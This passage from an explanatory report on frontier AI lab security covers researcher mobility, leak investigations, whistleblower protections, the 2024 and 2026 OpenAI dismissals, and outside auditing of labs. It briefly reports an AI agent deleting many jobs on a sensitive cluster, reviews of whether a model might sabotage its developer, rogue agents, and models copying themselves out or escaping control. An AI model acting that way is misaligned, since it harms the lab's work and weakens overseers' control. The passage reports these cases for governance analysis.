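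Bonuses and share sales can also create new risks. If everyone receives a bonus on the same date, many may leave the following week, and the analysts may struggle to check them all. xAI says it arranged Li's second share sale partly to keep him, and he resigned three days after the money arrived. A Californian lab can't easily solve this by demanding money back from people who join a competitor. The state's supreme court ruled in 1965 that a company couldn't end a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a rival.

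The researchers Axios describes care not only about pay but also about computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. A lab could probably keep some people by giving them computing power for a project they believe in, which also produces research. It can't do this for everyone, because computing power is scarce.

### Who gains when researchers move

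When a researcher leaves, a lab is more likely to think about the secrets she takes with her than about what it gains from new hires or what the whole industry gains when ideas spread. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known argument for the industry-wide gain in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston that had fallen behind it.

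Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while California did not. Gilson argued that this let Californian engineers move freely and take know-how with them, so good ideas spread quickly and new companies kept forming. Each employer would have preferred to keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's. But if every employer had kept its staff, Silicon Valley would have lost the exchange of ideas that made it successful. California's ban, which dates from 1872 and had nothing to do with technology, prevented this.

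A comparison of two places can't prove the cause, since they differed in many other ways. Later researchers found better tests:

- Bruce Fallick and colleagues (2006) found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in other technology districts. The same was true elsewhere in California, which fits Gilson's legal explanation, but not in other industries, which suggests that the law isn't the whole story.
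- Matt Marx and colleagues (2009) studied Michigan, which began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Inventors there became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still didn't enforce them.
- Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) studied Hawaii, which banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015. Job moves rose by 11 per cent and pay for new hires by 4 per cent.
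- Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that when a US state made non-competes easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16 to 19 per cent over the next ten years.

Some evidence supports restricting staff moves. Jessica Jeffers (2024) found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when non-competes became easier to enforce, although fewer new companies formed. This fits the usual argument for secrecy, that a company won't pay for research if rivals can get the results by hiring its staff. On balance, the studies still suggest that letting people move is better, at least for innovation in general.

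None of these papers covers frontier labs, and they count the spread of know-how as a benefit. That is reasonable for disk drives, but less clearly reasonable for a method that makes a model better at attacking computer networks. Researchers who change labs may also bring good safety practices with them, so stopping all movement would block some of the knowledge society most wants to spread. Access lists are a better way to protect the few methods that could do serious harm, because they don't prevent anyone from changing jobs.

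Labs that lose staff to each other may be tempted to agree not to hire one another's people. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over such agreements, brought on behalf of about 64,000 employees.

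## Telling a leak from a justified disclosure

When a lab finds its confidential information outside the company, it rarely knows at first whether someone stole it, disclosed it by accident or meant to report a danger. Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and the law sometimes protects whistleblowers even when the information they disclose is confidential. The lab therefore needs a procedure that limits the damage immediately but punishes nobody until it knows what kind of disclosure occurred.

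### Investigating a suspected leak

Suppose a newsletter describes a lab's unreleased training method. The lab can respond in eight steps:

1. Contain the leak. Withdraw public links, replace exposed passwords and cut off any account that is still sending data. Staff shouldn't confirm that the description is accurate, because competitors may doubt it.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs before the system deletes them, and record who handles the copies.
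3. Find out what left. Small details can help to date it. If the newsletter gives a setting that the lab changed in March, the information is older than that.
4. Ask someone independent whether the disclosure reported a danger.
5. Find out who had access, search their activity and then interview them.
6. Assess the harm, which depends on whether the recipient can use the information and how soon they would have discovered it anyway.
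7. Decide on discipline, a lawsuit or a referral to prosecutors.
8. Tell those affected, such as a partner whose plans were in the files. If personal data leaked, EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator.

The independent decision on whether the disclosure was justified comes before the search for its source, because managers can't forget a name once they have heard it. If the disclosure criticised them, they may hold it against the person for years, even if the lab takes no formal action. Waiting a day or two does little harm, since the lab has already closed the route the information took and copied the logs. If someone is still copying files, the lab can suspend the account without first deciding why they are doing it.

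The person who decides whether a disclosure was justified should not report to the managers of anyone under suspicion. A board member with no job at the lab could do it, or an outside lawyer with a technical adviser. The lab's own lawyers are a poor choice because their client is the company. The reviewer has to judge whether an employee could reasonably have thought, even if wrongly, that the information showed a danger or a broken law, whether the law protects reports to that recipient, and whether the disclosure included secrets that the warning didn't need. If the law protects the disclosure, the reviewer should be able to stop the search for its source, and the lab should investigate the danger instead.

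Interviews should wait until investigators have read the logs, a step that Google skipped with Linwei Ding.

Discipline should match what the lab has done in similar cases. If an executive described a restricted project at a dinner and only got a reminder, firing a junior researcher for the same thing will look like punishment for something else. The lab should give the accused person its reasons in writing and a chance to answer them.

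### How secrecy can silence a warning

Most rules that prevent theft also make it harder to report a danger. Logs used to catch thieves also record employees collecting evidence for a regulator. A confidentiality agreement that covers all nonpublic information also covers the results of a failed safety test that the lab hasn't published.

New employees are the least likely to know which channels are safe. They have just signed a confidentiality agreement, and few of them know anyone outside their own team. Someone on a temporary work visa who loses a job in the US may have only 60 days to find another sponsor, so after a mistake she could lose the right to stay in the country.

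When a project is restricted to people on an access list, a newcomer to it may not know whether telling the head of safety about a problem would itself be a leak. The lab can solve this by putting a safety specialist and a lawyer on every access list and giving each new member those two names.

### OpenAI's dismissals and exit agreements in 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that OpenAI had formally warned him after he sent the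 board a memo on weak security, and later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised and that they did not lead to his dismissal. It disagreed with much of what he had said about its security. Much less is public about Izmailov, who had worked on reasoning, spent time on the safety team, and later joined Anthropic.

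OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he raised security concerns, but they disagree about whether those concerns got him fired, and an outsider can't settle that. He sent the memo to the board, which is supposed to hear such warnings, but he sent the planning document to people outside the company, which an employer can normally forbid. If someone independent had judged the document separately from the memo, one side would now have better evidence for its account.

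A month later Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements promising never to criticise the company or mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back shares, some with his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless their agreement also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

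Companies often pay departing staff extra not to criticise them. OpenAI's terms were unusual because they put at risk pay that staff had already earned. The terms also did little to protect research, which a separate confidentiality agreement already covered. A lab can drop a ban on criticism without making its secrets less safe.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

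### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
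- to let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. OpenAI said it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

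The last request is the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee might decide after a week that the other channels have failed, and nobody can undo a publication. Under the letter's terms, staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, which partly addresses this problem. A lab could make the promise workable by giving its board a deadline, such as 30 days, for a reasoned answer. It would still have to trust employees not to reveal more than the warning requires.

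### What changed by 2026

OpenAI staff can now criticise the company much more freely. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote publicly in 2026, "I’m quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and said he was glad to be allowed to say so, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

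On 1 September 2026, The Information published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

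The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Greenblatt was also helping with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for it. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got nothing in writing.

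Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to that inbox, and that she reported her mistake immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. It also told NPR that all three people it fired had broken its rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

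However, the disappearing messages are weak evidence on their own. Korbak says they are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose an investigator thinks a given researcher has a 10 per cent chance of being the leaker, and that 90 per cent of leakers and half of innocent researchers use such messages (all three figures are invented). Learning that the researcher uses them raises the chance only to about 17 per cent. A lab that wants to preserve work conversations should name an approved app, ban disappearing messages for work and tell people before it investigates anyone.

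The dismissals also affected people who were not under investigation, as Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have made the company more reluctant to explain itself, because the reason it reportedly gave him for his dismissal made it look worse.

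In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say that it refused. This protects secrets fairly well and gives staff an approved way to raise concerns with outsiders, though OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public learns.

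### What the law protects

Since 2016, US law has given whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. An employer that fails to mention it in a confidentiality agreement can't win extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed the agreement in a federal trade secret suit.

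But the immunity doesn't apply to a danger that breaks no law or protect anyone who gets the information by breaking into a system. It also doesn't stop an employer from firing the person, which is a matter for employment law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The attorney general can act on such reports. California sued OpenAI in November over its handling of rogue agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

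SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who comes across a hidden test result while fixing a server. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or inside the company.

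Neither law protects a leak to a newspaper or a private safety group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made this point about the 2026 dismissals and added that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't have legal protection (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). That view is reasonable, since anyone can call themselves a safety organisation, but a list of approved organisations with strict confidentiality rules would answer much of the objection.

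The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Workers can go directly to an authority, including the AI Office. They can also go public if they reported to an authority and it did not act appropriately in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But they have to be reporting a breach of the law, so the directive may not cover a research plan that is dangerous but legal.

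The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than current federal rules. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report in good faith, and they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*.

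The bill would also protect people who report security failures that could let foreign powers steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That protection would probably have covered Aschenbrenner's memo, but not his sharing of a planning document with outside researchers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are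 Democrats, so it could well return.

### Which reporting policies are public

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Publishing the full policy lets applicants read the rules before they join and lets outsiders see whether a lab has kept its promises.

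SB 53 sets minimum standards for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but doesn't require publication. These developers must give the employees it covers an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Directors must see the reports at least quarterly, but a director or officer accused of wrongdoing doesn't see the report about them.

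Developers must also tell covered staff about their rights, either by displaying a notice and giving it to each new employee or by sending everyone a written notice once a year. A fast-growing lab should do both, because with only a yearly notice, someone could work there for almost 12 months before learning how to report a danger. The lab can also check whether its policy is working by asking a few people in their third week how they would contact a regulator without telling their manager.

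### Three invented disclosures

Suppose an engineer at a California lab sends a training recipe to a friend at a rival that has offered him a job. At the same lab, a safety tester finds that a new model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and her manager removes the result from the published safety report. The table compares the engineer's disclosure with two that the tester could make, one sending the result to the state attorney general and one sending it to a newspaper.

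| | Recipe to a rival | Test to the attorney general | Test to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report a danger? | No | Yes | Yes |
| US trade secret immunity | No | Yes, if she reports in confidence and suspects a broken law | No |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, because assessing such risks is her job | No |
| EU directive, if they worked in the EU | No | Yes, if she reported a breach of EU law to an EU authority | Only if earlier reports failed or the danger is imminent |
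| What the lab should do | Recover the files and discipline him | Leave her alone and investigate the missing result | Get an independent decision before any discipline |

The recipe case is easy to judge. If the engineer claims the method is dangerous, the reviewer should consider that, but the engineer could have warned an official without giving a competitor the instructions. The lab should write to the competitor's lawyers at once and ask them to isolate the files from the competitor's researchers.

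The report to the attorney general is also a fairly clear case, unless the tester adds something irrelevant. If she attaches the full training recipe, the lab could argue that she wasn't acting solely to report a violation, so she should send only what the official needs to understand the danger. If the lab fires her a month later, citing poor work, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

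The newspaper case is the hardest because the lab may have a legal right to fire her but good reasons not to. The reviewer should ask whether she tried the internal channel or a regulator first, and what answer she got. Dismissal might be fair if she went straight to a journalist and included test questions that could help someone make a weapon. But if she had reported the result twice and her manager had suppressed it both times, firing her would teach other testers to keep quiet. In that case, the lab should fix the internal channel and find out why a manager could remove such a result from a safety report.

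## Judging a lab's security from outside

Outsiders have difficulty judging how well a lab prevents leaks because the lab chooses most of what they see. Readers of the published safety report in the last example, for instance, could not have known that a manager had removed a result. A director can ask for any record and question the staff who keep it. An auditor can test samples of records, but only within a scope agreed with the lab. A regulator can demand documents, but mostly on subjects named in the law, which rarely include training methods.

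### Promises, self-reports and outside checks

Much of what labs publish about their security consists of promises or self-assessments, and outsiders have checked only a little of it.

Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", among other things. If it succeeds, it will be monitoring the work that produces its training methods as well as its weights.

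Anthropic reported on its own security in its August 2026 risk report. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report lists ten controls on model weights, such as making people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Its protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and the company said no frontier developer can yet stop them.

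A company's report on its own security is most believable when it admits something embarrassing. The same report describes an employee whose AI use nobody was logging. The employee's agents ran on a highly sensitive computing cluster, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion, not from its monitoring, so it might not have noticed if they had copied a training recipe instead.

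METR's reviews are closer to an outside check. METR (2026) received evidence that Anthropic had not published when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). However, both reviews were about the dangers of AI models, not how many employees can open a training recipe.

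Security certificates are also outside checks, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001 certification, an assessor confirms that the company manages information security systematically. The company has a large say in which controls it needs for both, so a lab that lets 2,000 people read a recipe could pass if its policy allows that access.

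Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar limit. It commits the company to a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on the risks of their most capable models. The table compares what five labs say about insiders or theft. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

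| Lab | What it promises | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders | Weights, plus a goal of monitoring all critical development |
| OpenAI | Screening and training for employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity | Weights, training data and customer data |
| Google DeepMind | Security matched to RAND's levels, rising with a model's dangerous capabilities | Weights |
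| Meta | Access limited to a core research team for models it rates as high-risk | The model |
| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state | "Critical model information", which could include insights |

None of the five clearly promises to let only a few people access training methods. In 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for several clearance levels, which would govern access to training techniques and settings as well as weights (Anthropic 2026). Its current policy mentions "regular-clearance" staff, so some levels evidently exist, but it includes no commitment about what they protect.

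Even a fairly specific promise can be hard to check. In an earlier policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this had to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The promise did not cover sophisticated insiders, and the debate that followed was partly about whether people at partner companies with physical access to the machines count as such insiders. An outsider would need the partners' access records to settle this, and a director could ask for them.

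### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the machines they run on against cyberattack. The Act's code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its security chapter agree to screen staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, train people to recognise insider threats, and confine models so they can't copy themselves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

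California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by "internal or external parties". They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can be fined for breaking the commitments in their published frameworks, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

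On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Rule | Date | Main security duty | Does it reach insights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Protect the model and its machines | Only indirectly |
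| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
| Illinois's audit requirement | 2028 | Undergo outside audits | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary controls, auditor and board committee | Depends on what each company includes |

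Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them, and it sent them questions that month. It could easily justify asking who can see unreleased weights under the AI Act's wording, but asking who can see a data-filtering method is harder to justify unless the same access lists protect both.

If an employee described a training recipe to a rival from memory, none of these rules would clearly require the lab to tell anyone. A lab whose shares trade in the US must also follow a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, which requires it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule could cover a recipe stolen from the company's computers, but not one an employee passed on from memory.

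Reporting duties can also discourage labs from looking for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that Europe's duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and finding out is expensive. Since a lab that never searches its logs has nothing to report, a director who hears that there were no leaks last year should ask how the lab looked for them.

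### Five questions to ask

The law leaves it to directors and auditors to ask how a lab protects its research insights. They can learn a lot from five numbers that a well-run lab should be able to produce within a day.

| Question | Answer that should worry the asker |
|---|---|
| How many people are on the longest access list for a restricted secret? | Nobody knows, or the list has grown as fast as the company |
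| What share of them have under six months' service? | About the same share as in the whole company |
| How many hours after leaving did the slowest leaver's last login end? | More than 24, or an average instead of the longest time |
| How many people lost access at the last review? | None, or the review didn't happen |
| How many contractors can see research? | "Our suppliers keep those records" |

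The thresholds are judgements, and a good answer to one question can hide a bad answer to another. For example, a lab can shorten its longest list by splitting it in two, even though the same people still have access to the same recipe. Anyone asking these questions should also find out how many people can open the material in practice, including system administrators and anyone whose AI assistant can search it.

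If recent hires make up the same share of a secret's access list as they do of the whole company, the list's owner is probably adding people as they join instead of asking who needs the secret.

Contractors are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a lab's headcount. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors vetted them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of finding out and said nobody had reached the weights. Both cases involved access to models rather than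 research, but a lab that leaves vetting to its suppliers may know just as little about contractors who do see research.

An auditor can check most of these answers without learning any secrets. For example, the access list for a compartment called "Heron" contains names, joining dates and the last time each person opened a file, but not how Heron works.

### One lab over two quarters

Suppose the growing lab from the earlier example has reached 3,000 people and adds 500 in each of the next two quarters. About 610 people join and 110 leave each quarter. Its longest access list protects a training recipe, and its board sees these figures:

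| Measure | Start | After one quarter | After two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Names on the longest list | 80 | 130 | 75 |
| Share with under six months' service | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Longest time to end a leaver's last login | 20 hours | 190 hours | 22 hours |
| People removed at the quarterly review | 6 | No review | 70 |
| Contractors with research access | 40 | 140 | 150 |

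In the first quarter, staff numbers rose by 17 per cent, and the list of people with access to the recipe grew by 63 per cent. At most 35 per cent of the company's staff had been there for less than six months, so the people on the list were now nearly as new as the staff overall. The lack of a review probably explains much of this. The recipe's owner was busy hiring and added 50 people to the list without removing anyone.

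The 190 hours came from a single leaver, who still had an account on a supplier's website. If the other 109 each lost access to their last account after four hours, the average was under six hours, and a board that saw only the average would not have noticed the problem. An auditor who checked a random sample of 30 of the 110 leavers would have had only a 27 per cent chance of including this one. If 11 leavers had live accounts, the same sample would include at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. Sampling is good at finding common failures, but a computer can find rare ones too by comparing every leaver with every login record, provided the suppliers hand over theirs.

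At the end of the first quarter, the board asks for an immediate review and tells the owner to justify each new name. The owner removes 70 people and adds 15, which brings the list down to 75. But the people who lost access may remember what they read, so up to 145 people could know the recipe. At the illustrative rate of one leak per thousand people per year, the chance of a leak within a year is then 13.5 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for the original 80. The lab can improve this estimate by checking its logs. If 40 of the 70 never opened the recipe, the number who know it falls to 105 and the chance of a leak to 10 per cent.

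The shorter list will protect later improvements to the recipe. The board should therefore welcome the review but ask why it came only after a bad quarter. It should also ask about the contractors, since their number more than tripled in the first quarter and hasn't fallen. Managers who can't get a new employee onto a project quickly may be using contractors instead.

### Publishing details that attackers can use

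The public can't see figures like these, and labs have a fair reason to withhold some of them. For example, it would help a spy to know that former employees' accounts stay open for eight days. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

But secrecy also hides weak security, and a lab can separate the information that helps attackers from the information that helps readers. The length of the longest access list is of little use to a thief who doesn't know what the list protects. The figure for slow logins is more useful to a thief, so the lab should tell its board and auditor at once and publish it after fixing the problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that puts frontier labs at roughly RAND's level 3, asks them to set dates for security improvements and report progress publicly. A lab can do that without describing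 how each control works.

Outsiders can also judge the redactions. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and to try to give a brief reason. It shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. When it commissions an external review, the reviewer sees nearly everything and comments on whether the redactions were reasonable. But its policy requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

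### Evaluators on the access list

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab for long periods, add to the number of people with access and may see more than most of its staff. If they work for several labs, one stolen laptop could expose all of those labs. A fast-growing evaluation firm also has the same problems with new and departing staff as its clients. Anthropic has already had trouble in other organisations' testing environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

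A lab can reduce the risk by applying all five measures to evaluators. Evaluators can work on the lab's own devices, use personal accounts that expire, and see only the compartments they need for their current question. Someone checking how quickly the lab closes accounts needs no access to research, but someone judging a new model design may have to see the design.

Restricting evaluators too tightly can make their findings worthless. If they see only what the lab selects and can publish only what it approves, the result is close to the lab reporting on itself. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable compromise. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They can't disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost and size, but they can otherwise publish criticism, including of Anthropic's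 conduct during the review.

The rules for embedded evaluators are less settled. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support them, including who should pay, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Who pays matters because an evaluator that gets most of its income from one lab may hesitate to embarrass it. In November, OpenAI invited the security firm Cathedral to attack its defences. Even when a lab hires excellent testers, as OpenAI did, its board should ask who decides whether the board sees the findings.

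### Government help with vetting

A private lab can check a candidate's degrees and court records, but it can't search intelligence files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some protections at RAND's top two levels may be impossible without government help. At level 5, access to certain insights would require a government clearance or an equivalent check. They describe clearances as an imperfect defence against planted agents, but a more direct one than compartments.

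The case for government vetting is strongest when the attacker is a state. An intelligence agency may know that a candidate's former employer is a front for foreign intelligence, or that someone already at the lab has become a target. It can also keep checking people after they start work, which would help with employees whom a state recruits years later.

One objection to requiring clearances is delay, which rules out clearing the whole company but not a few small teams. Suppose a clearance takes eight months. If all 2,450 of the growing lab's yearly hires needed one, more than 1,600 people would be waiting at any time. If only a list of 60 people needed one, and a fifth of them changed each year, about eight would be waiting.

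The effect on who can do the research is harder to avoid. US clearances normally require citizenship, so a lab that required them for its most important work would have to take its foreign researchers off that work, and some might leave. Clearances would also give the government power over a private lab's staff. Officials could delay or withdraw a critic's clearance, and a researcher who depends on one may be slower to report a danger, especially if the government is the lab's customer. Clearances also don't guarantee that their holders are trustworthy, since spies such as Aldrich Ames held them for years.

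Government vetting seems worth having for the few secrets that a lab must protect against the strongest states, provided that people can appeal to someone independent and don't lose their jobs over a refusal. For everything else, a government can help less intrusively by warning labs about front companies, recruitment methods and employees it learns are being targeted. A lab that can't say who is on its longest access list should fix that before it asks for clearances, because it needs to know whom to vet.
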